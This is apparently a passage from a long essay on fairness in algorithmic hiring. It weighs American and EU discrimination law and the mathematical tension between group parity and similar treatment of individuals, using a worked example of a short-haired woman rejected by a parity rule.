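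Comparing success rates between groups isn't enough either. In an example by Blum and Stangl, a quarter of each group is capable. The records label half of the capable women as unsuitable, but they also omit two thirds of the unsuitable women. A quarter of the recorded women therefore still appear capable, which matches the true share, so the comparison doesn't reveal the bias.

Accuracy after a rule takes effect can also be misleading. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, simulated lending in which defaults lowered credit scores and repayments did not raise them. Lending to more Black applicants made the bank's later decisions more accurate, because many of these applicants defaulted and the bank could then correctly reject them. A lender that tracked only its accuracy would have counted this as an improvement, so it would also need to track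 what happened to the borrowers.

Information about who made the past judgments would help more. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes a method that estimates each evaluator's bias for or against a group and uses the estimates to recover a more accurate ranking. The method estimates bias between groups, so an employer would have to treat long-haired and short-haired women as separate groups to find out whether managers had underrated either group.

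The most direct test is to hire some people whom the ordinary rule would reject and see how they do. In the hiring example, the employer could hire a random sample of long-haired women at 0.4 and compare them with short-haired women at 0.6. If the true success rates were 70 and 60 per cent, the employer would need about 350 women of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Few employers hire that many people for one job. The test also requires a measure of success that doesn't repeat the original bias. This is easier to find for loan repayments than for job performance, since the managers who underrated long-haired applicants may also assess their work.

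## Whether the law protects the individual or the group

Even if the short-haired woman could prove that the old scores were right and that she would have done the job well, she would still have to show in an American court that the employer discriminated against her because of her sex. That would be difficult, because the rule that rejected her did not use her sex as an input, and the employer hired women and men at the same rate under it.

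Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US statute on employment discrimination, allows two kinds of claim, which the U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). **Disparate treatment** is intentional discrimination, such as refusing to hire someone because she is a woman. **Disparate impact** is the use of a practice that is not meant to discriminate but harms one group much more than others. The original Act expressly prohibited only disparate treatment. In 1971 the Court interpreted it as covering disparate impact too, in a case about a company whose diploma and test requirements kept many Black workers out of its better jobs. Congress added disparate impact to the statute in 1991.

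A disparate-impact case has up to three steps. The plaintiff must first show that a particular practice causes a disparity between groups. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary for the business. If that defense succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by identifying an alternative that would meet the employer's needs with less disparity and that the employer refuses to adopt.

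In the hiring example, the ordinary rule accepts women at 43 per cent of the men's rate, far below federal agencies' benchmark of 80 per cent. Women could use this gap as the first step in a claim, and the employer would reply that the scores predict who will do the job well. The parity rule hires half of each sex, which removes this claim. It also leaves the short-haired woman without an obvious claim, because the penalty for short hair falls mainly on men.

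### A true generalisation about women

In 1978 the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart*, a case about pensions. The department employed about 2,000 women and 10,000 men. Men and women of the same age, seniority and salary received the same monthly pension, but women live longer on average, so their pensions cost more. The department therefore made women contribute 14.84 per cent more than men, which reduced their take-home pay.

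The Court held that the extra charge violated Title VII, although nobody disputed the statistics. Many women die earlier than the average man, and those women had paid the extra charge without drawing a longer pension. Justice Stevens wrote that even "a true generalization about the class" cannot justify disqualifying someone it doesn't apply to. If a job requires height, an employer can't turn away a tall woman because most women are too short. The department argued that women as a group lost nothing, since their contributions matched the cost of their pensions. The majority replied that the statute protects individuals, and that fairness between classes was a question for Congress.

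Chief Justice Burger and Justice Rehnquist of the U.S. Supreme Court would have let employers use reliable group statistics when they cannot assess the individual, as with lifespan. They accepted that an employer can't refuse women heavy work because most women are not strong enough, since a particular woman can show that she is. Even on their view, the short-haired woman could ask the employer to look at her own record.

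Under *Manhart*, the employer probably cannot answer a short-haired woman's disparate-treatment claim by pointing to the jobs it gave other women. But she would have difficulty proving disparate treatment at all. The Court's test was whether the employer would have treated a person differently "but for that person's sex". The parity rule relies on a true generalisation, that most short-haired applicants are men, and she is an exception to it. But the rule would also reject a man with the same hair and score, so on the simplest reading of the test her sex made no difference. Separate cutoffs for men and women plainly fail the test, because a man with a score of 0.6 may lose a job that he would be certain to get if he were a woman.

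She might argue instead that the rule puts her at a disadvantage for not looking like a typical woman. In *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989), the Court treated sex stereotyping as evidence of discrimination, after a partner at an accounting firm advised Ann Hopkins to dress more femininely and have her hair styled. But the parity rule also favors men with long hair, so a court might not find that it stereotypes women.

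*Manhart* probably also prevents employers from using sex merely to make a score more accurate. Wisconsin uses sex this way in its separate risk tools for male and female defendants, but Title VII doesn't govern sentencing or bail.

### A balanced total

In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), an employer defended itself with its final promotion totals, much as the parity employer might. Connecticut required candidates for permanent posts as welfare supervisors to pass a written test, which 54 per cent of the 48 Black candidates passed, compared with 80 per cent of the 259 white candidates. Four Black employees who had already done the job provisionally for almost two years failed the test and sued.

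About a month before the trial, the state promoted 11 Black and 35 white candidates from the list of those who had passed. That was 22.9 per cent of all Black candidates and 13.5 per cent of all white candidates. The state argued that it had a complete defence because the final result favoured Black candidates.

The Court disagreed by five votes to four. The state could defend the test only by showing that it measured skills the job required. Justice Brennan wrote that an employer may not discriminate against some members of a group merely because it treats other members well. He cited an earlier case in which a company refused to hire women with preschool children, although 75 to 80 per cent of the people it hired for the job were women.

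Justice Powell, dissenting, thought the majority had confused two kinds of claim. He argued that the four employees had proved discrimination with group figures for the test, so the state should have been free to reply with group figures for the whole process. I think his objection to the majority's logic is reasonable, but the majority's position makes more sense as a protection for people excluded by an irrelevant test.

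By inference, the ruling in *Teal* may give the short-haired men a claim that the short-haired woman doesn't have, and equal hiring rates would not defeat it. The test in *Teal* disproportionately screened out Black candidates, and the plaintiffs were Black. The preference for long hair disproportionately screens out men. Of the applicants who pass the ordinary cutoff of 0.5, 66 per cent of the men and 87 per cent of the women remain after the penalty for short hair. The men's rate is 76 per cent of the women's, just under the 80 per cent benchmark, and hair has nothing to do with the job.

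Even that claim depends on whether a court examines the hair adjustment separately from the rest of the software. Connecticut's test was a separate step with its own pass mark. A trained model combines hair and experience into a single score, and the 1991 amendments allow a court to treat an employer's whole process as one practice if its elements cannot be separated for analysis. Here, the whole process hires men and women equally. Someone who could rerun the model without the hair adjustment would have a better chance of persuading a court to consider that adjustment on its own.

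Regulators have been more lenient than the Court about balanced totals. Under federal guidelines at the time of *Teal*, agencies would not usually take enforcement action over one component of a process if the total showed no adverse impact. The agencies also said that this did not settle the law, and that a rejected individual could still sue. A parity rule could thus protect an employer from enforcement action but not from applicants' lawsuits.

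### Changing a rule because of its results

In *Ricci*, an employer discarded a selection procedure because of who had passed it. In 2003, 118 firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, took exams for promotion to lieutenant or captain. On the lieutenant exam, 58 per cent of white candidates passed, compared with 32 per cent of Black candidates and 20 per cent of Hispanic candidates. All ten candidates eligible for the eight vacant lieutenant posts were white. Seven white and two Hispanic candidates were eligible for the captain posts. The city threw out the results, saying it feared a disparate-impact suit, and white and Hispanic firefighters who had done well sued.

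The Court ruled for them by five votes to four. It held that the city had acted because of race, whatever its motive. To justify that, the city needed "a strong basis in evidence" that keeping the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. The gap in pass rates was not enough, because the exams were job-related and the city had no strong evidence that an equally valid alternative with less disparate impact was available.

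This may give the short-haired woman her best argument. The Hispanic plaintiffs belonged to one of the groups with low pass rates, and they lost their chance at promotion because the city objected to the overall results by race. She could similarly argue that the employer dropped a sound rule because too few women passed, even though she had passed. A court might still answer that she lost her place because of her hair. If it accepted her argument, the employer would need strong evidence that the old rule was unlawful. Such evidence would be hard to find if the scores were accurate, and easier to find if biased managers had lowered the women's scores.

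The employer would rely on a different passage, in which the Court said that Title VII allows an employer to consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. Lipton and colleagues acknowledge that group-blind training resembles this kind of advance design. On that reading, an employer that trains its model on past applicants before advertising a job is designing a test. An employer that retrains its model after scoring this year's applicants, because it dislikes the result, looks more like New Haven.

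Advance design may still have limits. The city suggested that it could have raised the weight of the oral exam from 40 to 70 per cent, which would have allowed it to consider three Black candidates for the vacant posts. The Court found no evidence that this weighting was equally valid, and said the change could well have violated the statutory ban on altering test scores by race. Parity training also changes weights to alter group totals, but it can do so before anyone has applied.

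### Men who lose their places

The most recent of the four cases affects the men more than the short-haired woman. Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, had worked for Ohio's Department of Youth Services for more than 20 years. According to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), she alleged that the department denied her a promotion and later demoted her because of her sexual orientation. A lesbian woman got the promotion.

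The federal appeals court for Ohio required majority-group plaintiffs to meet a higher standard of evidence, known as the "background circumstances" rule. SCOTUSblog's *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025) reports that the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that rule on 5 June 2025 and sent the case back. The Court did not decide whether Ames, the plaintiff, had suffered discrimination. Justice Jackson wrote that Congress had established "the same protections for every 'individual'", as quoted in OPB's *Supreme Court makes it easier to claim 'reverse discrimination' in employment* (2025). The decision affected lawsuits in 20 states and the District of Columbia.

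The short-haired woman gains little from this, since proving that sex caused her rejection is just as hard as before. Men are better placed because, by inference from *Ames*, any man who lost a job under either kind of parity rule and sued for disparate treatment would face only the ordinary standard of proof, even though the rule was meant to help women.

### Whether training can do what a cutoff cannot

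None of these four cases involved a trained model. Separate cutoffs are the easier question, because another 1991 provision forbids employers to use different cutoff scores on employment-related tests on the basis of race or sex. Lohaus and colleagues note that the ban applies even to affirmative action. A court might have to decide whether a software score counts as such a test, but even if it doesn't, the reasoning in *Manhart* would be an obstacle to separate cutoffs.

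The Supreme Court has sometimes allowed employers to consider sex openly. In *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), it upheld the promotion of a woman with an interview score of 73 over a man with 75. Under an affirmative-action plan for jobs in which women were badly underrepresented, the agency treated sex as one factor among several and did not set a lower pass mark for women.

Supporters of group-blind training can say that it avoids the problem altogether, because the finished model doesn't use anyone's sex as an input. Lipton and colleagues reply that disparate treatment includes deliberate discrimination through proxies, such as the literacy tests that American states used to stop Black citizens from voting. They also argue that a group-blind model that exactly reproduces separate cutoffs should be just as legally suspect as the cutoffs themselves.

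Lohaus and colleagues extend this argument to real networks. They regard their open network, which corrects for apparent sex, as disparate treatment. Because parity-trained networks make very similar decisions, Lohaus and colleagues conclude that these networks also treat people differently by sex and are likely to be unlawful in many American settings. This is convincing for photographs, which reveal sex almost perfectly, but less so for hair length in the hiring example, where the rule treats one woman in five as though she were probably a man.

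The less the features reveal about sex, the less a group-blind rule resembles separate cutoffs, and the easier it may be to defend. But in the hiring example, the rule also harms the most women when the features reveal little about sex. A court that judged rules by their resemblance to separate cutoffs could therefore be most lenient towards those that are worst for women like her.

In *Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board* (2023), an appeals court upheld a policy that used neutral criteria to broaden access, though it ruled under the Constitution and not Title VII. A selective public school had reserved places for the top students at each local middle school, and Asian American students' share of offers fell from 73 to 54 per cent under the policy. The judges compared these students' success rate with that of other applicants, not with their own rate in earlier years, and found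 no disparate impact. By that method, men in the hiring example could not complain merely because their acceptance rate had fallen, since it still equals the women's. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024.

### Federal enforcement after April 2025

In an April 2025 executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. That September the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles complaints under Title VII, moved to close its pending disparate-impact cases. In December the Justice Department removed disparate-impact provisions from its regulations for organisations that receive federal money.

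An executive order cannot repeal the disparate-impact provision that Congress added to Title VII in 1991, and rejected applicants can still sue under it themselves. But such cases require data on an employer's whole applicant pool, which is much harder for an individual to get than for a federal agency. The order therefore weakened one of the main legal reasons to adopt a parity rule, the fear that the government would challenge the ordinary one. It did not weaken the ban on disparate treatment, which is the basis for most objections to separate cutoffs.

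### European Union law

EU law similarly distinguishes between direct and indirect discrimination. An apparently neutral criterion is indirectly discriminatory if it puts one sex at a particular disadvantage, unless the employer can show that it is an appropriate and necessary way to pursue a legitimate aim. Penalising short hair puts men at a disadvantage, so the short-haired woman at first seems to be in the same position as in the United States.

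A 2015 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice may help her, however. In *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria*, an electricity company had placed meters six or seven metres above the ground in a mainly Roma district, where customers couldn't read them. A shopkeeper there who was not Roma complained, and the court held that the ban on ethnic discrimination also protects people outside the ethnic group who suffer the disadvantage alongside it. If the same principle applies to sex, a woman could challenge a criterion that mainly disadvantages men but disadvantages her too. This is an inference from a case about ethnicity, but that case fits her situation better than any of the American ones.

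The employer might defend the rule as positive action, meaning a measure to help an underrepresented group. Lohaus and colleagues suggest that the EU leaves more room than the United States for correcting indirect discrimination, but that room is limited in hiring. In *Marschall* (1997), the Court of Justice accepted a preference for equally qualified women, provided that the employer assessed each candidate individually and could still choose the man. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a Swedish rule that could favour a less qualified candidate of the underrepresented sex. With separate cutoffs, the employer hires some women who score 0.4 ahead of men who score 0.6, which looks unlawful under *Abrahamsson* if the scores are accurate. If the records understate women's ability, the employer could argue that these women are no less qualified than the men.

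Testing for such problems requires data about people's groups. The EU's general data protection law restricts the processing of especially sensitive data, including ethnic origin and health. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, made an exception for high-risk systems, a category that includes recruitment software. Providers could process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice. They had to restrict access to the data and delete it afterwards. An employer would need the exception to compare ethnic groups but not to compare men and women, because sex is not on the list of especially sensitive data. The exception does not authorise different cutoffs for different groups, which remain a question for discrimination law.

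### Admissions offices that could not use race

American universities faced the employer's choice long before it became a technical question in machine learning. Several states banned them from considering race, but many admissions officers still wanted a diverse class. Economists asked how an admissions office that wanted diversity would respond to a ban.

Chan and Eyster (2003), in *Does Banning Affirmative Action Lower College Student Quality?*, modelled an admissions office that values both diversity and academic quality. If one group has lower average qualifications and the office cannot use race, it may do best by giving less weight to qualifications or by admitting partly at random. A ban meant to make admissions more meritocratic can therefore produce an academically weaker class. Parity likewise led to weaker hires in the hiring example when hair revealed nothing about sex.

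In *An Economic Analysis of Color-Blind Affirmative Action*, Fryer, Loury and Yuret (2008) modelled colleges that may not see race but may use proxies for it. Such a college shifts weight from academic traits that predict performance to social traits that predict race. Using data on students at selective colleges, they estimated that this lowers students' expected performance, compared with using race openly, by about as much as ignoring standardised test scores would. The estimate does not count Black applicants who lost places because their backgrounds resembled those of white applicants.

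They also modelled how applicants would respond, and found that the colour-blind policy weakens the reward for effort. Under the group-blind parity rule, for example, someone who raises a score from 0.4 to 0.6 gains nothing, because the rule accepts long-haired applicants at both scores and rejects short-haired applicants at both. With separate cutoffs, the same improvement raises a man's chance of acceptance from zero to one third and a woman's from two thirds to certainty.

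In June 2023 the Supreme Court extended the restriction to most of the country in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*, which ended race-conscious admissions as universities had practised them. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that a university may still consider an applicant's account of how race has affected their life, as long as it judges the applicant as an individual. He also warned universities not to recreate the old system through essays or other means.

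The first results differed between universities. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Black students made up 5 per cent of the first class admitted after the ruling, compared with about 13 per cent in recent years. At Yale the share stayed at 14 per cent. Yale may have relied more on proxies, attracted different applicants, or persuaded more admitted students to enrol. Even with a stable share, the short-haired woman's problem could occur if a university admitted Black applicants from poor neighbourhoods in place of stronger Black applicants from wealthy ones. To find out, researchers would need the applications of the Black students it rejected.

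## Whether one classifier can satisfy both kinds of criterion

The American universities that lost race-conscious admissions wanted both a diverse class and fair treatment for each applicant. A classifier can trivially satisfy both group and individual fairness criteria by giving every applicant the same chance of admission. This treats similar people similarly and accepts all groups at equal rates, but it ignores everything the applicants have done. Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025), in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, therefore go too far in stating that the two kinds of fairness cannot both hold when groups have very different features. The harder question is how much an institution has to give up to get both.

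### The largest gap that similar treatment allows

Individual fairness limits the gap between groups as well as the gap between individuals. Suppose every woman in the hiring example has a male partner. If two partners are at distance 0.1, their chances of getting the job can differ by at most 10 percentage points. The men's and women's hiring rates can therefore differ by at most the average distance between partners. The smallest average that any pairing achieves is the earthmover distance, another name for the Wasserstein distance:

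d_EM(S, T) = min Σ h(x, y) d(x, y).

Here h(x, y) is the share of pairs that join person x in group S to person y in group T. Dwork and colleagues prove that if the metric never exceeds 1, the largest gap an individually fair rule can leave equals this distance.

When the metric is the difference in scores, the cheapest pairing lines up the men and the women from lowest to highest:

| Pairs out of 100 | Woman's score | Man's score | Distance | Midpoint |
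|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 20 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

The average distance is 0.2, so the gap can be at most 20 points. The lottery in which each person's chance equals their score produces exactly that gap. The stricter of the earlier metrics puts any two different scores at distance 1. Under that metric, at most 60 of the 100 women can have a partner with the same score, so the limit rises to 40 points, which is the gap under the ordinary cutoff.

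The theorem does not prevent a fair rule from closing the gap. In this example, however, closing it makes the scores useless. Under either metric, people with equal scores must have equal chances, and the accuracy of any such rule is

50% + ½ × (men's hiring rate − women's hiring rate).

A gap of 40 points gives 70 per cent accuracy, a gap of 20 gives 60 per cent, and parity gives 50 per cent, the same as a coin toss.

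Suppose the employer also had results from a relevant skills test on which men and women had the same distribution of scores, and the metric counted differences in those scores. The employer could then satisfy both criteria by basing each applicant's chance on the test alone, and would choose better than by tossing a coin.

Dwork and colleagues describe a similar collapse in lending. A minority makes up a tenth of the population, and the metric divides everyone into a cluster with low credit scores and a cluster with high ones. Ninety per cent of the minority and 10 per cent of the majority are in the low cluster. If a lender must treat people within each cluster alike and show its better offer to equal shares of both groups, it has to show that offer equally often to both clusters. Without the equal-shares requirement, a lender hostile to the minority could treat similar people alike and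 still show the low cluster an offensive advertisement. This would drive away most of the minority but only a tenth of the majority.

### Equal scores in different groups

Benítez-Peña and colleagues give a more general argument for the conflict. They start with finished scores that are distributed differently in two groups, and look for the adjustment that changes the scores least while giving both groups the same distribution. They argue that this adjustment, T, must use group membership, so there is some score ŷ at which

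T(ŷ, a) ≠ T(ŷ, b).

Two people with that score are at distance zero but get different results.

Xu and Strohmer (2024) analyse this adjustment in *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness*. When the groups are the same size, the adjustment gives each person the average of their own score and the score of the person with the same rank in the other group. These averages are the midpoints in the table. The short-haired woman at 0.6 moves up to 0.7, while a man at 0.6 moves down to 0.5 or 0.4, depending on how the employer breaks ties among the men.

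Xu and Strohmer prove that this adjustment violates Dwork's condition at every scale, provided that the original scores do not already satisfy parity and both groups include people at every score. Adjusting everyone only part of the way also violates the condition, because even a small adjustment gives different scores to people who had the same score. The proof covers only the adjustments that lose the least accuracy for a given reduction in the gap, so it does not rule out other useful rules, such as the one based on the skills test. Benítez-Peña and colleagues cite the paper more broadly, as showing that the two kinds of fairness are incompatible except in trivial cases.

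Both arguments measure similarity by the original score, without regard to group. Xu and Strohmer contrast this with relative similarity, under which people are alike if they have the same rank within their own groups. The short-haired woman then resembles a man at 0.8, and the adjustment treats them alike. Under this metric the conflict disappears, because people of equal rank in the two groups can be paired at distance zero. The earthmover distance is therefore zero, and every individually fair rule satisfies parity.

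In the hiring example, the most accurate rule of this kind gives each person a chance of being hired equal to their rank within their own sex. It hires half of each sex with 60.8 per cent accuracy. The short-haired woman's chance is 80 per cent on average, compared with 45 per cent for a man with the same score. Dwork and colleagues suggest adjusting the metric in this way when the original does not capture potential that people lacked the resources to develop. If the scores are accurate, though, the rule gives people of equal ability different chances of being hired.

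Xu and Strohmer also consider a looser form of individual fairness, in which people within distance ε of each other must get results within δ of each other. This leaves some room to treat people with identical scores differently. Let L be the largest change that the full adjustment makes to anyone's score. They prove that the adjustment meets the looser requirement whenever

L ≤ (δ − ε)/2.

The factor of 2 is needed because two similar people can each move by L in opposite directions. In the hiring example L is 0.2, so the guarantee requires δ to be at least ε + 0.4. Two applicants with the same score could then end up 0.4 apart, which would not be similar treatment. If the regulator allows a δ of only ε + 0.2, the theorem guarantees that the employer can move everyone halfway, which would reduce the difference between men's and women's average scores from 0.2 to 0.1.

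The required tolerance can also be large in real data. Xu and Strohmer predicted the grades of 20,454 law students with a linear model and adjusted the predictions for parity between white and non-white students. They estimated L at 0.959, so the theorem guarantees full parity only if similar students' predictions are allowed to move about 1.9 grade points further apart. Allowing a third of that movement guarantees a third of the adjustment toward parity. These are worst-case figures, so most pairs of similar students would probably see smaller differences.

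Wu and colleagues describe an experiment that fits the theory, in which Zhou applied the disparate impact remover to US census income records. Individual fairness fell more when the groups' features were further apart. It was also more likely to fall when the groups differed in their averages than when they differed only in their spread.

### Fair affirmative action

Dwork and colleagues propose a compromise that they call fair affirmative action. It requires parity between the groups and similar treatment within each group, but relaxes similar treatment between groups. With women as the group to be helped, it works in two steps:

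1. Match each woman to a lottery over the men. Similar women must get similar lotteries, and the lotteries together must cover all the men equally. Among the matchings that do this, choose the one with the smallest average distance between women and the men they match.
2. Find the best individually fair rule for the men alone, but count the employer's losses on the matched women as well. Each woman then gets the treatment of a man drawn from her lottery.

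If μ_x(y) is the probability that woman x draws man y, the loss from giving man y outcome a becomes

L′(y, a) = L(y, a) + Σₓ μ_x(y) L(x, a).

The result satisfies parity because the women as a group are treated like a representative sample of the men. It also satisfies Dwork's condition for any two people of the same sex, so if the metric is the difference in scores, the short-haired woman has the same chance as every long-haired woman with her score.

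The table applies the method to the hiring example, with the employer hiring half of each sex. The last column shows a simpler alternative that Dwork and colleagues also discuss. It keeps parity between the sexes and similar treatment within each sex, but drops all comparisons between men and women.

| Score | Men's chance | Women's chance, fair affirmative action | Women's chance, simpler alternative |
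|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10% | 40% | 30% |
| 0.4 | 30% | 52% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| 0.8 | 70% | 66% | 90% |
| Overall accuracy | – | 56% | 58% |

The short-haired woman and the employer both do better under the simpler alternative. But Dwork and colleagues prefer the two-step method because it protects women from an employer that wants them to fail. The matching in the first step does not depend on the employer's losses, so the employer cannot freely choose the weakest women and the strongest men. Under the simpler alternative, the employer could give the women at 0.2 the best chance and the women at 0.8 the worst.

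An employer could carry out the simpler alternative by drawing a random cutoff for each sex, between 0.1 and 1.1 for men and between −0.1 and 0.9 for women. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) proposes random cutoffs of this kind for each group. Exact parity sometimes has no solution in the paper's setting, so the designer can permit a gap of a chosen size.

Both versions give up equal treatment for men and women with equal scores, and both need to know each applicant's sex. Because they avoid sharp jumps between similar people, they are also much less accurate than separate cutoffs, which reach 66 per cent.

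The two-step method does not always preserve the order among women, either. Suppose the regulator again treats any two different scores as entirely different. The first step then matches as many women as possible to men with the same score, and every way of matching the rest is equally good under this metric. Of every 100 women, 40 score 0.2, but only 10 of every 100 men do, so the other 30 women are matched to men at 0.6 or 0.8. Of the 30 women at 0.4, 10 are also matched to men at 0.6 or 0.8. If the employer hires every man at 0.6 or above, it hires three quarters of the women at 0.2 and only a third of those at 0.4. The short-haired woman at 0.6 gets the job, but an employer using this metric would need a separate rule to preserve the order among the women below her.

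### Training with two penalties

A more common approach is to penalise both kinds of unfairness while training the classifier. Benítez-Peña and colleagues give the general form:

minimise (prediction loss) + λ_G × (group unfairness) + λ_I × (individual unfairness).

The designer chooses the two weights. In the hiring example, let the prediction loss be the error rate and the group unfairness be the gap between men's and women's hiring rates. Let the individual unfairness be the average difference in chances between two randomly chosen applicants with the same score. Four rules then compare as follows, in percentage points:

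| Rule | Error | Gap between sexes | Difference between equal scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single cutoff of 0.5 | 30 | 40 | 0 |
| Separate cutoffs, with parity | 34 | 0 | 16 |
| Group-blind parity | 35.6 | 0 | 24.6 |
| Same chance for everyone | 50 | 0 | 0 |

With λ_G = 1 and λ_I = 0.5, separate cutoffs have the lowest total, at 42. If the designer lowers λ_G to 0.2, the single cutoff has the lowest total, at 38. If the designer instead keeps λ_G at 1 and raises λ_I above 1, giving everyone the same chance has the lowest total. The penalties set how much each kind of unfairness counts, but they do not remove the conflict between the two criteria.

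Separate cutoffs produce less error and less individual unfairness than the group-blind rule. Letting the rule use sex therefore reduces the unequal treatment of people with equal scores, though it makes that treatment more visible. If the employer cannot use sex, the group-blind parity rule is best under the original weights, and the short-haired woman loses her place again. Raising λ_I above about 0.58 prevents this, but only because the best available rule in the table is then the one that gives everyone the same chance.

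Benítez-Peña and colleagues reviewed methods that handle both kinds of fairness and found that designers have little guidance on choosing the weights. Most of the tests used the same few datasets, chiefly the US census income, COMPAS and German credit records. Only 56 per cent of the methods had publicly available code.

The individual penalty can also miss the short-haired woman altogether, depending on how the designer measures similarity. Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo (2026), in *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness*, build networks that link people according to the fairness criterion and use the links to adjust the data or the predictions. They tested the method on simulated data and standard benchmarks. One of their measures of individual unfairness is the average difference between a person's prediction and the predictions for their five nearest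 neighbours:

CON = (1/n) Σᵢ |f(xᵢ) − average of f over the five nearest neighbours of xᵢ|.

Pérez-Peralta and colleagues measure nearness by the ordinary geometric distance between people's features. In a large pool of applicants, the short-haired woman's five nearest neighbours also have short hair and a score of 0.6. The group-blind parity rule rejects all of them, so her treatment counts as fair under their measure. They acknowledge that averaging over neighbours can hide unfairness. To protect her, the designer would have to leave hair out of the distance.

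### Fairness for many subgroups

Subgroups such as short-haired women fall between whole groups and single individuals. A designer following *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* might try to protect the short-haired woman by requiring parity for her subgroup too.

This does not work for a group-blind rule in the hiring example. Suppose the employer must hire at the same rate from all four combinations of sex and hair length. The most accurate group-blind rule that does so accepts short-haired applicants at 0.2 and 0.8 and long-haired applicants at 0.4 and 0.6. These are half of each combination, and the rule is 54.8 per cent accurate. The short-haired woman at 0.6 still loses her place, this time partly to short-haired women at 0.2. With separate cutoffs for men and women, the employer also accepts half of each combination but hires her, and accuracy is 66 per cent.

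Another subgroup criterion, multicalibration, requires scores to be right on average within each of many subgroups. It could help when a score ranks a minority group's candidates in the wrong order. But the scores in the hiring example are already accurate for all four combinations, so multicalibration would not require the employer to change how it uses them.

Kim, Reingold and Rothblum (2018), in *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness*, come closer to protecting individuals. They compare sets of pairs instead of sets of people. For a collection C of such sets, a rule f must satisfy

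E|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ E[d(x, x′)] + τ for every set in C,

where each average runs over the pairs in the set and τ is a small tolerance. They call this metric multifairness. Comparing only broad groups would protect people weakly. If one group has much better credit than another on average, the average distance between them is large, and a lender could favour even unqualified members of the first group over qualified members of the second. They therefore recommend a much richer collection, such as all the sets that a short decision tree can pick out.

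A useful set for the short-haired woman contains the pairs of applicants who have the same score but different hair lengths. The average distance in this set is zero, yet the group-blind parity rule gives opposite decisions to 53 per cent of the pairs, so it fails. Because the guarantee is only an average, a rule that passes with a tolerance of 5 points could still give opposite decisions to 5 per cent of the pairs, and the short-haired woman could be in one of them.

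The method does not need a complete metric. A panel of experts judges the distance between randomly chosen pairs, and the number of judgments required is roughly

log(|C|/δ) / (γτ²),

ignoring constants and smaller factors. Here |C| is the number of sets, δ is the permitted chance of failure, and γ is the share of all pairs that the smallest set contains. Pairs with equal scores and different hair make up about 12 per cent of all pairs in the example. With 1,000 sets at least this large, a tolerance of 5 points and a 5 per cent chance of failure, the formula gives about 34,000 judgments. Increasing the number of sets to a million raises this by only 70 per cent. Halving the tolerance quadruples it, and so, nearly, does adding a set that contains only the pairs at 0.6.

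Kim, Reingold and Rothblum prove that no method can avoid the dependence on log |C| and still make useful predictions in general. But they note that a regulator could help with small sets by choosing which pairs to show the experts. Requiring parity for every combination of traits can demand far more data. Wu and colleagues list survey categories with 6 religions, 7 races, 20 countries of origin and 3 sexual orientations, which produce 2,520 combinations. The German credit records cover 1,000 people, which is fewer than one per combination.

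Metric multifairness can stop a rule from penalising short hair, but it does not give the employer another way to reach parity. If the employer can use neither hair nor sex, parity again makes the scores useless. Kim, Reingold and Rothblum suggest combining an ordinary metric with one that treats the top percentiles of each group as similar. An employer could do this accurately only if its rule could identify each applicant's group.
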